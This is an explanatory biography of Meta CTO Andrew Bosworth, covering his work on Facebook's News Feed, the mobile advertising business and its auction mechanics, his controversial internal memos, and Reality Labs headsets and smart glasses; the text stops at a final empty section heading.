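# The career of Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer

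## From Harvard and Microsoft to Facebook's News Feed, up to 2012

Andrew Bosworth, whom colleagues call Boz, is an American software engineer and executive. He is chief technology officer (CTO) of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and runs Reality Labs, its division for headsets and smart glasses. He joined in January 2006, when the company was still called Facebook, after its only product. It renamed itself Meta in October 2021 to reflect founder Mark Zuckerberg's plans for the metaverse, a set of shared virtual worlds, but the website kept the old name.

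Bosworth's four large assignments at Meta have been News Feed, the advertising business, Reality Labs and, lately, the company's own use of AI. He also held smaller ones in between. He told Lenny's Podcast in 2024 that for a long time he changed jobs almost every six months, so the dates between 2007 and 2012 are approximate.

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 2004–2006 | Developer at Microsoft, on the diagram-drawing program Visio |
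| 2006–2007 | Engineer at Facebook: News Feed and anti-abuse systems |
| about 2007–2008 | Site speed and reliability |
| 2008–about 2010 | Founder and head of Bootcamp, the course for new engineers |
| about 2010–2012 | Head of messaging, Groups and Messenger teams |
| 2012–2017 | Head of advertising products |
| 2017– | Head of the division now called Reality Labs |
| 2022– | Chief technology officer |
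| 2026– | Also head of AI for Work (getting staff to use AI tools) and of the Agent Transformation Accelerator (changing the company's work through AI agents) |

### Harvard and Microsoft

Bosworth grew up on a farm outside San Jose, California, and became interested in computing through video games. In the Harvard engineering school's *Alumni profile*, he recalls wondering how a flying game made its computer-controlled planes fly realistically. A friend from 4-H, an agricultural youth programme, taught him to program in QBasic, a beginners' language.

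Bosworth graduated from Harvard with a degree in computer science in 2004. Harvard undergraduates often lead the small classes, called sections, that accompany a professor's lectures. Bosworth did so for the introductory course, CS50, and in his final year he was head teaching fellow for CS182, the introduction to artificial intelligence, as he said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth About Orion and Reality Labs* (2024). Zuckerberg, then in his second year, was randomly assigned to Bosworth's section.

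Bosworth likes to joke that Zuckerberg was building Facebook when he should have been studying for CS182. He told Harvard SEAS that the site launched on 12 February 2004, two weeks after the course's finals, but it actually launched on 4 February.

He then went to Microsoft. According to an older official Meta biography, he worked on Visio for almost two years, but Bosworth told Stratechery it was about 15 months. His figure is more likely, because only about 19 months separate a summer 2004 graduation from his first day at Facebook.

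Bosworth's move to Facebook began with an instant message from a company recruiter about an AI role. He took the interview largely because it gave him a free trip home to see his family. He and Zuckerberg were not close, and he learned only later that Zuckerberg had wanted someone who knew AI for a product he had in mind, News Feed, and could think of only Bosworth.

Bosworth joined Facebook on 9 January 2006. Accounts differ on which engineer he was. *Andrew 'Boz' Bosworth*, Meta's current official biography, describes him as roughly the tenth, and Harvard SEAS puts him in the first dozen. In 2009, Bosworth wrote on Facebook's engineering blog that about 15 engineers were supporting 5 million users when he joined. He told Lenny's Podcast that nine engineers were already there and that six people, including him, started on the same day. That makes fifteen, so any position from tenth to fifteenth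 is a fair description.

### How the first News Feed worked

In early 2006, Facebook's home page showed users little beyond their own notifications. In *How Facebook's Most Hated Feature Became the Future of the Company*, Ingram (2016) reported a tenth-anniversary discussion in which the original team described how users checked on friends by clicking on each profile in turn and trying to remember whether anything had changed since last time. Ruchi Sanghvi, the product manager, said the idea for News Feed came from watching people do this. News Feed gathered the changes into one list on the home page.

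To build a user's feed, a program has to collect the recent actions of the user's friends, pick the ones worth showing and put them in order. Doing this when the user opened the page would probably have been too slow on the hardware Facebook had. Its servers therefore built each feed in advance, held it in memory and rebuilt it every 30 minutes, Bosworth told Harvard SEAS. A photo posted at noon might not appear until 12:30. Posts began to appear in real time only in 2009, according to D'Onfro in *Facebook's News Feed is 10 years old*.

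A rough sum gives a sense of the load. Facebook had about 10 million users at launch, and 30 minutes is 1,800 seconds. If the servers rebuilt every feed on schedule, they had to finish

10,000,000 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 5,600 feeds a second,

day and night, and each one meant going through the activity of a whole circle of friends. The true figure may have been lower, since Facebook had no need to rebuild feeds for people who had stopped logging in. It was still a great deal for a company whose engineers, short of capacity, might drive to an electronics shop, buy parts and put together a server themselves. Memory and bandwidth often ran short. Bosworth wrote a second program that constantly checked whether the feed system was running and telephoned him when it was not, at whatever hour, so that he could get up and fix it.

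How the system chose and ordered items is harder to establish. The best evidence is a group of patent applications that Facebook filed on 11 August 2006, less than four weeks before launch, and an application sets out a design, which may differ from the code that ran. Bosworth, Cox and colleagues (2010), in *Generating a feed of stories personalized for members of a social network*, describe roughly this sequence:

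1. The system records members' actions, such as joining a group or adding a photo, in one database, and keeps their relationships in another.
2. It combines the two, so that a bare action becomes a statement about a member and that member's friends.
3. It finds actions with something in common and merges them. In the worked example, which Google Patents reproduces, separate notices about a group for the band Green Day collapse into one item: a member and fifty others have joined.
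4. It weights each item by the reader's "affinity" for it, an estimate of how much the reader will care, and puts the highest first. News that the reader's brother has had a baby goes above news of a break-up between two other members.
5. It stores the finished list and sends it out when the reader's page needs it.

The fourth step makes this a ranked feed, a list that a program orders by likely interest and not by time alone. In *Providing a newsfeed based on user affinity for entities and monitored actions*, Bosworth and Cox (2013) estimate a reader's affinity for a story from the reader's affinity for the people in it and the kind of action it reports. Affinity for a person rises with the frequency of contact, and each contact loses value over time at a rate the inventors call a decay factor. Ten visits to a friend's profile last week would count for more than ten visits last spring. The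 patent's claims name these elements but give no formula or weights.

### The revolt of September 2006

Facebook launched News Feed on 5 September 2006, after about nine months of work and without warning its users. Bosworth had just left on holiday. Cox, Sanghvi and the engineer Kang-Xing Jin expected users to be delighted, but the first reactions they saw on Zuckerberg's computer were furious.

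The feed showed friends only what they could already find by visiting a profile. But a change of relationship status that a few people might have noticed over a week now reached everyone at their next login. Bosworth has more than once compared this to a loud party where the music cuts out mid-sentence and the whole room hears the last thing you said. He concedes that Facebook botched the rollout.

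Hundreds of thousands of users mobilised against the feature within 24 hours, according to a textbook from Saylor Academy. Ten years later, Cox remembered waking up to a protest group of more than a million. He had probably compressed the timeline, since in an account that AIPressRoom reposted, the protest passed a million within two weeks, which fits the textbook better. A million was about a tenth of users, and Sanghvi recalled the same share threatening to delete their accounts or boycott the site. All of these figures were given later, and none should be relied on heavily.

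Zuckerberg's first post in reply, on the evening of 5 September, began "Calm down. Breathe. We hear you," and many readers found it condescending. In a second post, three days after the launch, he apologized ("We really messed this one up") and explained new privacy controls that let users keep their own activities out of the feed. The controversy then died down.

The team had a reason to keep News Feed that outsiders could not see: the protest groups were spreading through it. When a student joined one, the feed showed this to the student's friends, with a link to join too. Before September 2006, it would have been much harder for so many strangers to find each other over a shared grievance. Bosworth told the Los Angeles Times in 2011, in remarks that Business Insider repeated, that this was when he realised how big Facebook's opportunity was. He also says that usage doubled at once and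 never fell back. He describes this in economists' terms as a gap between stated and revealed preferences, because people wrote that they hated the feed but kept refreshing it.

This is decent evidence that the feed held attention, but weaker evidence that the protesters were wrong, because someone anxiously checking what the site has just shown their friends also counts as usage. The doubling figure comes from company insiders. Saylor Academy reports instead that the number of subscribers nearly doubled by the start of the next semester, and Facebook had opened to the general public in late September 2006, which would account for much of that growth. When it apologized the second time, Facebook kept the feed but changed the controls, so the complaint about privacy had some force even inside the company.

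### Who created News Feed

Meta's older biography of Bosworth says he created News Feed, and the current one says he built it. Bosworth claims less credit, saying that he built the back end, Chris Cox built the front end, Sanghvi was product manager, and the three of them "built News Feed together". D'Onfro counts four main builders, adding Jin. Bosworth also says Zuckerberg already wanted the product and hired him to help make it. Cox, who had arrived earlier, recalled talking with co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and early employee Adam D'Angelo about a newspaper for each user's world.

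The patents divide the credit similarly. The affinity patent names only Bosworth and Cox, and the personalised-feed patent adds Sanghvi, D'Angelo and Thyagarajapuram Ramakrishnan. A third, *Dynamically providing a news feed about a user of a social network* (Zuckerberg, Sanghvi and colleagues, 2010), has eight inventors, including Bosworth and Cox. Patents are an imperfect guide to who did the work (Jin is on none of these three), but they date from before anyone knew the feed would succeed or carry Facebook's advertising.

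Bosworth claims more credit for ranking. He told The Verge, "I built all the AI, the ranking," and said that, as far as he knew, it was the first ranked content feed. Cox is a co-inventor on the affinity patent, so it is doubtful that Bosworth did all the design himself, though he may have written all the code.

Accounts of the first version of News Feed suggest it contained little AI. AIPressRoom calls the original system "remarkably simple". The newest items mostly came first, and staff adjusted the order by hand to bring up well-liked posts and keep some variety. Cox described the early ranking as "turning knobs". Saylor Academy describes a reverse chronological list, and *The People Deliberately Killing Facebook*, a later critique in Where's Your Ed At, describes a "relatively unsophisticated chronological feed". D'Onfro dates the ordering algorithm to 2009.

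Most of these accounts can be reconciled. If a story's score falls quickly with age, a list ordered by score will look much like one ordered by time. Setting the weights by hand could also be described as turning knobs. The 2009 date is hard to reconcile with patent applications from 2006 that already order stories by affinity, unless Facebook replaced one method with another that year. Bosworth therefore has a good claim to have built an early ranked feed, perhaps the first on a social network. Calling it "AI" is generous, at least in the present sense of a program that learns from data, because Cox's description makes it unlikely that the feed used one. Bosworth is probably best described as the main engineer of News Feed's underlying system and one of several people who created the product.

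### Spam, Bootcamp and Messenger

While working on the feed, Bosworth also tried to stop spammers and programs that copied users' data off the site in bulk, which he says nobody had asked him to do. His first defence produced a report that somebody had to read. For about two years he woke every four hours to check it, and if an attack was under way he responded manually.

*Automatically managing objectionable behavior in a web-based social network* (Bosworth, Marlette and colleagues, 2012), which Facebook filed in February 2007, describes a more automatic method. The system counts how many times a user performs each kind of action and compares the count with a limit. The first claim in RPX's entry of the same title sets a higher limit for actions that affect people in a specific group and a lower one for actions that affect people outside it. An account that wrote to strangers would thus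 reach its limit much sooner than a student who wrote to classmates.

After working on site speed for a time, Bosworth turned to the growth of the engineering team. It had more than doubled in size every year and was about to pass 150 people, the point at which, according to a popular theory, a group becomes too large for everyone to know one another. He told Zuckerberg, according to VentureBeat, that he wanted every new engineer to report to him for the first six weeks, and Zuckerberg agreed. The program, called Bootcamp, began in the summer of 2008.

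Everyone went through Bootcamp, from new graduates to directors. Recruits got real tasks the first time they opened their laptops, often fixing bugs on the live site, and many had code running there within a week. Rotating senior engineers reviewed their work and held office hours for questions recruits might be too timid to ask elsewhere. At the end, the recruits chose their own teams, having already tried out several. Bosworth, who signed his 2009 account as Bootcamp's "drill sergeant", listed some side benefits, though he offered no measurements: bugs got fixed that no team would otherwise have touched, mentors got practice at managing, and classmates stayed in touch after they had spread across the company. The programme was a response to growing pressure on Facebook's engineers, as the number of users per engineer rose from about 300,000 when he joined to 1.2 million by late 2009.

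He next led the merger of Facebook's separate Messages and Chat products, and then led the Groups and Messenger teams. Harvard SEAS says he "co-invented" both Groups and Messenger. He cannot have co-invented the original Groups feature, because Facebook had group pages in 2005, before he arrived, and users organised the News Feed protest on them. It is safer to say that he led the work on both products. Colleagues who had stayed in one specialism were winning promotions in these years, and Bosworth has said that he probably seemed slow beside them.

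Bosworth became the person new engineers asked about Zuckerberg. Around 2010 he posted his answer, "Working with Zuck", inside the company, and Facebook put it on its engineering blog after The Wall Street Journal mentioned it. Bosworth makes four points in the note. Zuckerberg expects debate, and although he seldom gives way on the spot, an objection that comes with an alternative may change his mind over the following weeks. He is unsentimental and will drop a year's work overnight, so it is wiser to get attached to a product's goals than to its design. He judges products by using them, so the best way to talk him out of a bad idea is to build it and let him try it, though the idea may turn out not to be so bad. He also pushes people to do more, in less time, than they think reasonable.

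The note is admiring, as company-published writing about a chief executive usually is, but Bosworth was franker than he had to be, warning of "sometimes even schizophrenic" changes of direction. He wrote that he trusted Zuckerberg's bold decisions because he had been wrong about enough major ones that succeeded.

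## Running Facebook's advertising products, 2012 to 2017

In early 2012, Facebook was preparing to go public, and its users were moving to phones, where it earned almost nothing. In its *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012), the filing that precedes a public share sale, Facebook reported 845 million monthly users in December 2011. More than 425 million of them used its mobile products, which carried no ads. The company warned investors that its revenue could suffer if people used phones instead of computers.

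Facebook first tried to fix the problem before Bosworth was involved. In March 2012, it began including "sponsored stories" in the mobile News Feed, according to an amended filing quoted by The Fonecast, but it still described its mobile revenue as not meaningful.

### What Zuckerberg asked for

Zuckerberg took Bosworth for a walk in the early summer of 2012, just after Facebook's initial public offering. Bosworth was six months from a long-planned sabbatical and knew almost nothing about advertising. Zuckerberg told him there were at least four opportunities on mobile worth a billion dollars each in the next six months, and that he could unlock one or two and then go on holiday. This account comes from *How Zuckerberg's Old TA Helped Facebook Master Mobile Ads* (2015), a Wired article by Cade Metz that University of Hermes reposted. Bosworth told Stratechery that he said no twice before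 he took on ads.

That summer, his team gave advertisers a much larger audience for promoted business pages in the mobile feed. Facebook had previously shown a page only to people whose friends had "liked" it, but now it could show the page to anyone whose profile and activity suggested an interest. Businesses already had pages that worked on phones, so the hard part was the targeting.

Facebook (2013) reported that mobile's share of advertising revenue rose from 14% in the third quarter of 2012 to 23% in the fourth. That was about $306 million for the fourth quarter, or $1.2 billion a year at that pace. Business Insider, summarising a Wall Street Journal account, describes the request as a billion-dollar business in six months. Facebook had reached that target at its fourth-quarter pace, though the ads it introduced in March gave it a head start.

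In December, two days before Bosworth was due to leave on a trip, Zuckerberg asked him to run engineering for all of the company's advertising products. He accepted and cut the trip to two months. His job later widened. MMA Global's *Andrew Bosworth*, a biography from his time in the post, lists his responsibilities as engineering, product, research, analytics and design for ads and business pages.

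Bosworth did not run sales. The sales staff worked under Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, and David Fischer, whom MIT Technology Review's *Business Impact* calls vice president of advertising and global operations. Fischer's group devised campaigns for large clients such as American Express and, according to Fortune (2013), persuaded sceptical advertisers to try mobile. Bosworth helped pitch mobile to advertisers, calling it "the ultimate branding device" at a marketing conference in Germany, according to AdExchanger's *Dmexco*.

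### How an ad reached the feed

Phones had no room for the right-hand ad column that Facebook used on computers, so the feed was the obvious place to put ads. Bosworth saw this as a return to an old idea, because the 2006 News Feed had carried paid "flyers" until Facebook dropped them as a distraction. He thought of the feed as a market in which paid and unpaid items compete for attention. Feed ads took up more of a phone's screen than ads usually did on a computer, which MIT Technology Review gives as one reason they drew so many clicks.

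To buy an ad on Facebook, an advertiser first chose a format, an audience and a bid. In 2012 Facebook offered more than 25 formats, and the purchasing page was full of trade jargon. Early the next year, Bosworth, the product manager Fidji Simo and designers under Margaret Stewart removed formats that performed worse than others with the same purpose. Bosworth thought this largely explained the growth in 2013, but he offered no test that separated its effect from the year's other changes.

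Facebook then had to find people likely to respond. It used what they had put in their profiles, the pages they had liked and the ads they had hidden. Each time there was a place to fill, an automated auction compared the eligible ads. Facebook's guidance for advertisers reduces the score to three terms:

total value = bid × predicted response rate + quality

Suppose one shop bids $2 for a click and has a 1% chance of getting one, while another bids 80 cents and has a 4% chance. Without the quality term, the first ad is worth 2 cents each time it appears and the second is worth 3.2 cents, so the lower bidder wins. But if people tend to hide the second shop's ad and the quality term takes off 1.5 cents for that, the ad's value falls to 1.7 cents and the first shop wins.

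The predicted response rate came from machine learning, so AI was a large part of Bosworth's job years before chatbots. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2014) describes one version of the system. A set of decision trees, each a sequence of yes-or-no questions, sorted every possible showing of an ad by features of the user and the ad. A logistic regression then weighted the trees' answers and combined them into a probability of a click. The combination predicted clicks better than either method alone, and the past behaviour of the user and the ad was more informative than the immediate context. Facebook had to keep retraining the system because its predictions got worse as the data aged. Bosworth ran the organisation that used these predictions but did not co-write the paper.

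Facebook set the price by the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, under which a winner pays for the value that its presence takes away from the other bidders. Google's search ads used the generalised second price, under which each winner pays just enough to beat the bidder below. The difference matters when there are several places to sell, for example when two places will bring 100 and 50 clicks and three advertisers value a click at $10, $8 and $2.

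- Under the generalised second price, if all three bid honestly, the top bidder pays $8 a click and makes 100 × ($10 − $8) = $200. By bidding $7 it would drop to the second place, pay $2 a click and make 50 × ($10 − $2) = $400. It therefore has a reason to bid less than a click is worth to it.
- Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, the top bidder pays $500. Without it, the second advertiser would get 50 more clicks, worth $400, and the third would get 50 clicks, worth $100. Its profit is $1,000 − $500 = $500, against $400 in the second place, so honesty pays.

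If advertisers bid honestly, Facebook collects $600 in total under its own rule and would collect $900 under the other, but in practice advertisers would stop bidding honestly under the other rule. Ron Berman, a marketing professor at Wharton, told Metz that Facebook's type of auction encourages truthful bids but does not maximise revenue. Facebook expected to earn more from this auction in the long run, because advertisers could spend their effort improving their ads instead of outguessing rivals. John Hegeman, who oversaw the auction under Bosworth, said that ads also competed with friends' posts for space.

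Bosworth said that before 2012, whenever Facebook wanted more money, it "would just pull the lever" and show more ads. This risked annoying users and making the ads less effective. Advertisers could then leave, and Facebook would have fewer ads to choose from when matching them to each person. He preferred to attract advertisers by getting them better results.

Advertisers paid for clicks or for each time an ad appeared, but Bosworth wanted to measure "lift", the extra sales an ad causes. The usual way to measure lift is to withhold an ad from a random group. If 1,200 of 100,000 people who could see the ad buy the product, compared with 1,000 of 100,000 who could not, the ad caused about 200 sales, regardless of how many buyers clicked on it. To measure purchases in physical shops, Facebook worked with data companies such as Datalogix, which collected buyers' email addresses and phone numbers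 that Facebook could match to accounts. In 2015 Bosworth conceded that linking ads to sales in this way "isn't quite happening yet". The matching also added to the common complaint that Facebook gathered too much personal information.

### From $4 billion to $40 billion

Meta's official biography says that Bosworth led his product group in "taking annual revenue from $4B/yr to $40B/yr in 5 years". The company's accounts give these figures:

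| Year | Advertising revenue | Growth | Mobile share of ad revenue, fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $4.28 billion | 36% | 23% |
| 2013 | $6.99 billion | 63% | 53% |
| 2014 | $11.49 billion | 65% | 69% |
| 2015 | $17.08 billion | 49% | 80% |
| 2016 | $26.89 billion | 57% | 84% |
| 2017 | $39.94 billion | 49% | 89% |

The biography's claim of a tenfold rise in five years is close. That would be growth of about 58% a year, and the actual rise, by a factor of 9.3, is about 56% a year. But the five years run past August 2017, when he moved to hardware. The quarterly figures in Facebook (2017) add up to $32.5 billion for the twelve months to June, the last full quarter before he left. That is 7.6 times the 2012 total, or growth of about 57% a year. The biography therefore gets the speed of growth about right but overstates how much of it happened under him.

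Mobile became the majority of Facebook's advertising revenue in the last quarter of 2013, according to Digital Commerce 360. By the third quarter of 2015 its share was 78% (Facebook, 2015), or about 74.5% of all revenue. Some accounts of Bosworth's career give 78% as the share of all revenue. Desktop ad revenue fell 7% over the year to that quarter (VentureBeat, 2015), so all the growth in advertising revenue came from mobile.

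It is harder to say how much of this growth was due to Bosworth. Facebook had 1.06 billion monthly users at the end of 2012 and, according to Facebook (2018), 2.13 billion at the end of 2017. The larger audience accounts for a factor of about 2 in the 9.3-fold increase in advertising revenue. The remaining factor of about 4.6 is higher advertising revenue per user, which rose from roughly $4 to $19 a year. That factor slightly overstates how much ads on Facebook improved, because the revenue includes Instagram, which Facebook bought in 2012, while the user count excludes people who used only Instagram.

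Revenue per user rose for different reasons in different years. Facebook's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* shows that in 2015 the average price of an ad rose 140% while the number of ads fell 38%. Facebook had replaced some ads outside the feed with fewer, more prominent ones, and people on phones saw fewer ads than people on computers. In 2016 the price rose only 5% and the number of ads rose 50%. Although Bosworth disliked simply showing more ads, Facebook got most of that year's growth that way, partly because it had more users and partly because it put ads in the feed more often. Facebook also lists two other causes: a growing number of advertisers, for which the sales staff can share credit, and better ads, the cause closest to Bosworth's work.

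The mobile advertising market was growing too, but Facebook was growing much faster. Fortune (2014) cited an eMarketer forecast of $31 billion for mobile advertising that year, with Facebook's share approaching 22%, nearly four times its share in 2012. Bosworth deserves a good deal of credit for the product that made this possible, but no one can separate his contribution from the work of Simo, Hegeman, Fischer and others, or from the advantage of owning an app that so many people opened every day.

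### "The Ugly"

On 18 June 2016, a day after Facebook Live carried the fatal shooting of a man in Chicago, Bosworth posted an internal memo called "The Ugly". He argued that Facebook should keep connecting people, even though some would use the connection well and others badly. He acknowledged that people might die as a result: "Maybe someone dies in a terrorist attack coordinated on our tools" (Vanian, 2021, *Meet Facebook’s new tech chief Andrew ‘Boz’ Bosworth*). He also wrote that anything that connected more people more often was "*de facto* good", and that this justified all the company's work on growth, including "questionable contact importing practices".

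BuzzFeed News published the memo on 29 March 2018, less than two weeks after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke. Zuckerberg called Bosworth a talented leader who said many provocative things, and said that he and most people at Facebook had strongly disagreed with this one. "We've never believed the ends justify the means," he said. Bosworth wrote that he had not agreed with the memo "even when I wrote it" and had meant to raise issues that deserved more discussion.

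There is some support for Bosworth's claim that he never agreed with the memo. Facebook had an argumentative internal culture, and someone who only wanted to defend growth would have had little reason to bring up terrorism. But he wrote "we believe", defended particular practices and gave no hint that he disagreed, so the memo does not read like a devil's advocate's exercise. Zuckerberg's account of strong disagreement also suggests that colleagues took it as a real opinion. In 2024 Bosworth gave Stratechery a milder explanation, calling the memo "a clean bit of rhetoric" and an almost oversimplified version of the argument, and regretting its lack of nuance. That explanation is easier to believe, and most likely he exaggerated a view he partly held.

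He also told Stratechery that he had nothing to do with the practices in the memo because he ran ads, not growth. He did run ads, but the ads business benefited from those practices. Facebook's annual report for 2016 lists user growth among the causes of higher advertising revenue.

### The post on the 2016 election

Bosworth discussed his years in advertising in "Thoughts for 2020", an internal post of 30 December 2019. The New York Times published it on 7 January 2020, and he then posted it publicly. He wrote that Facebook was responsible for Donald Trump's election because Trump had won by running the best digital advertising campaign Bosworth had ever seen. He rejected the explanations most people gave. Russian interference, he wrote, was real but had not decided the result. He called Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data and worked for Trump, a "total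 non-event" and said its methods did not work.

Bosworth, who described himself as a committed liberal, wrote that he badly wanted to prevent a second Trump victory but that Facebook should not change its rules to do so. He compared the temptation to that of Galadriel in *The Lord of the Rings*, who refuses the Ring because its power would corrupt her. The comparison is awkward because Galadriel gives up the power, while Facebook kept it. In an open letter in October 2019, more than 250 employees had already objected to the company's policy on political ads. They wanted Facebook to hold political ads to the same standards as other ads and to restrict their targeting. Facebook could have applied both changes to every party.

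Bosworth's judgement that Cambridge Analytica was a "non-event" has held up fairly well as a claim about votes. In October 2020, Britain's data regulator reported that the firm had mostly used common methods and that its staff had doubted some of its claims. But the judgement is much too dismissive about privacy. The firm's data came from as many as 87 million users, most of whom had not agreed to share it, and in 2019 Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty to settle a wider American privacy case that followed the scandal.

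Bosworth's praise for Trump's campaign is more doubtful. He wrote that the campaign had not spread misinformation or told different people different things. But in October 2016, Green and Issenberg reported in Bloomberg Businessweek that a senior campaign official described three operations to discourage particular groups from voting, one of them aimed at Black Americans. They also reported that the campaign planned to use Facebook posts visible only to people it selected. Bosworth had unusually good access to the evidence on how the campaign used Facebook's tools, but he had also been in charge of those tools, so his praise was partly for his own product.

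## Building headsets and glasses at Reality Labs, 2017 to 2026

In August 2017, Bosworth left advertising to run Facebook's consumer hardware. Zuckerberg had offered him the job while visiting Bosworth's newborn daughter, and Bosworth at first said no. He told Stratechery that he had been "by far the most vocal critic" of the hardware work inside the company. Facebook had given up on having its own phone, and he thought it had done well since then as an app on other companies' devices. It had little experience building a platform, the system on which other companies' apps run.

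Zuckerberg wanted Facebook to have its own platform because Apple and Google controlled the existing ones. The two companies write the operating systems of nearly all smartphones, run the app stores and decide what data an app may collect. Zuckerberg argued in a 2015 email that this left Facebook vulnerable and that it needed a stronger position in whatever came after the phone. Blake Harris later published the email in *The History of the Future*, his history of Oculus. Apple exposed this vulnerability in April 2021, when it began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Meta estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in sales in 2022, roughly what Reality Labs had lost the year before.

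Zuckerberg asked Bosworth to write down what the project would have to look like for him to support it. Bosworth believed more in augmented reality, which adds images to the wearer's view of the real world, but most of the money was going into virtual reality (VR), so he wrote mainly about that. He thought a headset had to be more than a toy, and he imagined lifelike avatars and virtual offices good enough that colleagues in different countries could work as if they shared a room. Writing this persuaded him to take the job.

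Bosworth took over Oculus, the headset maker that Facebook had bought in 2014 for about $2 billion, along with its research group and Building 8, a laboratory for other devices. The research group became Facebook Reality Labs in 2018. Facebook gave the whole division that name in 2020, then shortened it to Reality Labs when the company became Meta. The division also housed FAIR, the company's AI research laboratory, for a time starting in 2022.

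### Quest headsets

Oculus had set goals for capability, cost, timing and adoption when Facebook bought it. Bosworth said in a 2024 interview with the writer Matthew Ball (*Interviewing Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth on the Metaverse*) that every one was wrong by a factor of at least ten. He also found the team split. The original leaders wanted to keep improving the Rift, a headset that plugged into a PC costing about $2,000. John Carmack, the games programmer who was Oculus's chief technologist, wanted a cheap headset that worked on its own.

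Bosworth agreed with Carmack that headsets should not be wired to a PC. He reasoned that an accessory for gaming PCs could never be a big enough business to hold Facebook's interest, and that on a PC Facebook would be competing with Steam, the dominant games store. He allowed the Rift one more generation and let Gear VR, a holder that turned a Samsung phone into a headset, run its course. He suspected Gear VR was underpowered, but it would have been a much cheaper way to reach a mass market if it had been good enough.

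Quest, which went on sale in May 2019 for $399, contains a phone-type processor, a battery and a display behind magnifying lenses. Software combines images from outward-facing cameras with motion sensor readings to work out the head's position and direction. The earlier Oculus Go could track only direction, so when a wearer leaned forward, the whole scene moved forward too. Bosworth told Stratechery that he had liked the bet anyway, because if people had accepted this limitation, headsets might now cost $50 or $100.

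Quest 2 followed in October 2020. It was better than the first model and $100 cheaper, and Bosworth expects to remember it especially fondly at the end of his career. Quest sales also peaked with it. By early 2023 Meta had sold nearly 20 million Quests across all models, according to figures that its VR chief gave staff and The Verge reported.

The Quest Pro of 2022 cost $1,500 and did badly enough that Meta cut the price by a third within five months. Bosworth defends it as a necessary step. It introduced "pancake" lenses, which fold the light's path so the optics can sit closer to the face, and Meta used them in the Quest 3 a year later. His defense is a fair account of the engineering, but it doesn't explain why Meta had to sell the intermediate step to customers at that price.

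Quest 3 added good colour video of the wearer's surroundings, with virtual objects drawn into it. Bosworth considered this the last missing piece of a mainstream platform and described strong momentum inside the company after the launch. When Ball asked him what stood between headsets and sales of 100 million a year, he named three obstacles, though he wasn't sure of their order: too little to do in a headset, the price, and a long list of discomforts that ran from motion sickness to flattened hair. In the third quarter of 2026 Quest sales fell again, and Zuckerberg told investors that Meta would release new VR devices only when it had "major breakthroughs", according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026). Meta has not announced another Quest.

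### Portal

Building 8's main legacy was Portal, a screen with a camera for video calls, which Facebook launched in late 2018. Its software panned and zoomed to keep people in the frame, so a grandparent could talk to a child running around a kitchen. It worked well, but Facebook was asking people to put its camera in their homes a few months after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Many reviewers said they liked the device but didn't trust the company, even though it supplied a plastic cover for the lens.

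The pandemic helped Portal's sales for a while. In 2022 Meta turned Portal into a product for businesses, then ended it that November. Bosworth told staff that breaking into the business market would have taken too much time and money.

### Ray-Ban glasses, Orion and the problem of heat

Facebook's first glasses, Ray-Ban Stories, came out in September 2021. EssilorLuxottica, Ray-Ban's owner, made the frames, and Facebook added two cameras, microphones and small speakers aimed at the ears. Wearers could take pictures, listen to music and make calls through a phone. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Meta had sold about 300,000 pairs and that fewer than a tenth of them were in use in a given month.

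The second version, Ray-Ban Meta, went on sale in October 2023 with a better camera and an AI assistant. The assistant responded only to voice at first, but in the following months Meta let it use the camera as well, so that a wearer could look at a menu and ask for a translation. The glasses send the image through the phone to Meta's servers, where a large model produces the answer, and the speakers read it out. EssilorLuxottica had sold about 2 million pairs by early 2025, and it sold more than 7 million Meta glasses during 2025. It is unclear how much the assistant contributed to these sales, since the camera and sound improved at the same time and Meta added more styles, including sports glasses under the Oakley brand.

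Neither version had a display. Orion, a prototype that Meta showed in September 2024, could place images across 70 degrees of the wearer's view through transparent lenses. The wearer controlled it by voice, eye movement and a wristband that detected the electrical signals that drive the hand. The wristband's technique came from CTRL-labs, a start-up that Facebook bought in 2019. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, said Orion made every other such device he had used "feel like a mistake", despite its low resolution, but his demonstration was short and arranged by Meta. Each pair reportedly cost $10,000 to make, and Meta decided not to sell Orion.

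Orion also needs a separate pocket-sized "puck", and the reason is the engineering limit that Bosworth stresses most. Heat restricts what fits in a pair of glasses more than the density of chips does. Manufacturers can put more transistors into each square millimetre, but the transistors still turn electricity into heat, and glasses have no fan and rest against skin. A rough sum gives the scale. In still air, a warm surface sheds about 10 watts per square metre for each degree that it is warmer than the room. Suppose the frames have 100 square centimetres of exposed surface and can run 10 degrees above room temperature before the wearer objects:

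10 × 0.01 × 10 = 1 watt

The processor, radio, cameras and display have to share that watt, while a phone's processor alone can use several. On a hot day the glasses can use even less power, because the air is already close to the temperature of the frames. A denser chip helps only if it does the same work with less energy.

Orion's designers therefore divided the computing between the glasses and the puck. The glasses handle the urgent calculations, mainly those that hold an image in place as the head turns. The puck does the rest and sends the results over a wireless link. This moves the heat from those calculations to the wearer's pocket, though the radio uses part of the glasses' one-watt budget.

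Meta Ray-Ban Display, which went on sale in the United States in September 2025 for $799, is much more modest than Orion. It comes with the wristband and has one small display, in the right lens, covering about 20 degrees. It shows messages, directions and live captions of speech, but doesn't anchor virtual objects in the room as Orion does. Two of Zuckerberg's demonstrations failed on stage at the launch. Bosworth explained afterwards that in one, the command to start the AI had activated every pair of Meta glasses in the building, which overloaded the server. The other, a video call that Zuckerberg couldn't answer, failed because of a bug that appeared when a call arrived just as the display went to sleep. In January 2026 Meta postponed sales in Britain, France, Italy and Canada, saying that American demand had exceeded supply, though this is weak evidence of the glasses' popularity without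 a figure for the supply.

### The 100-gram VR Glasses

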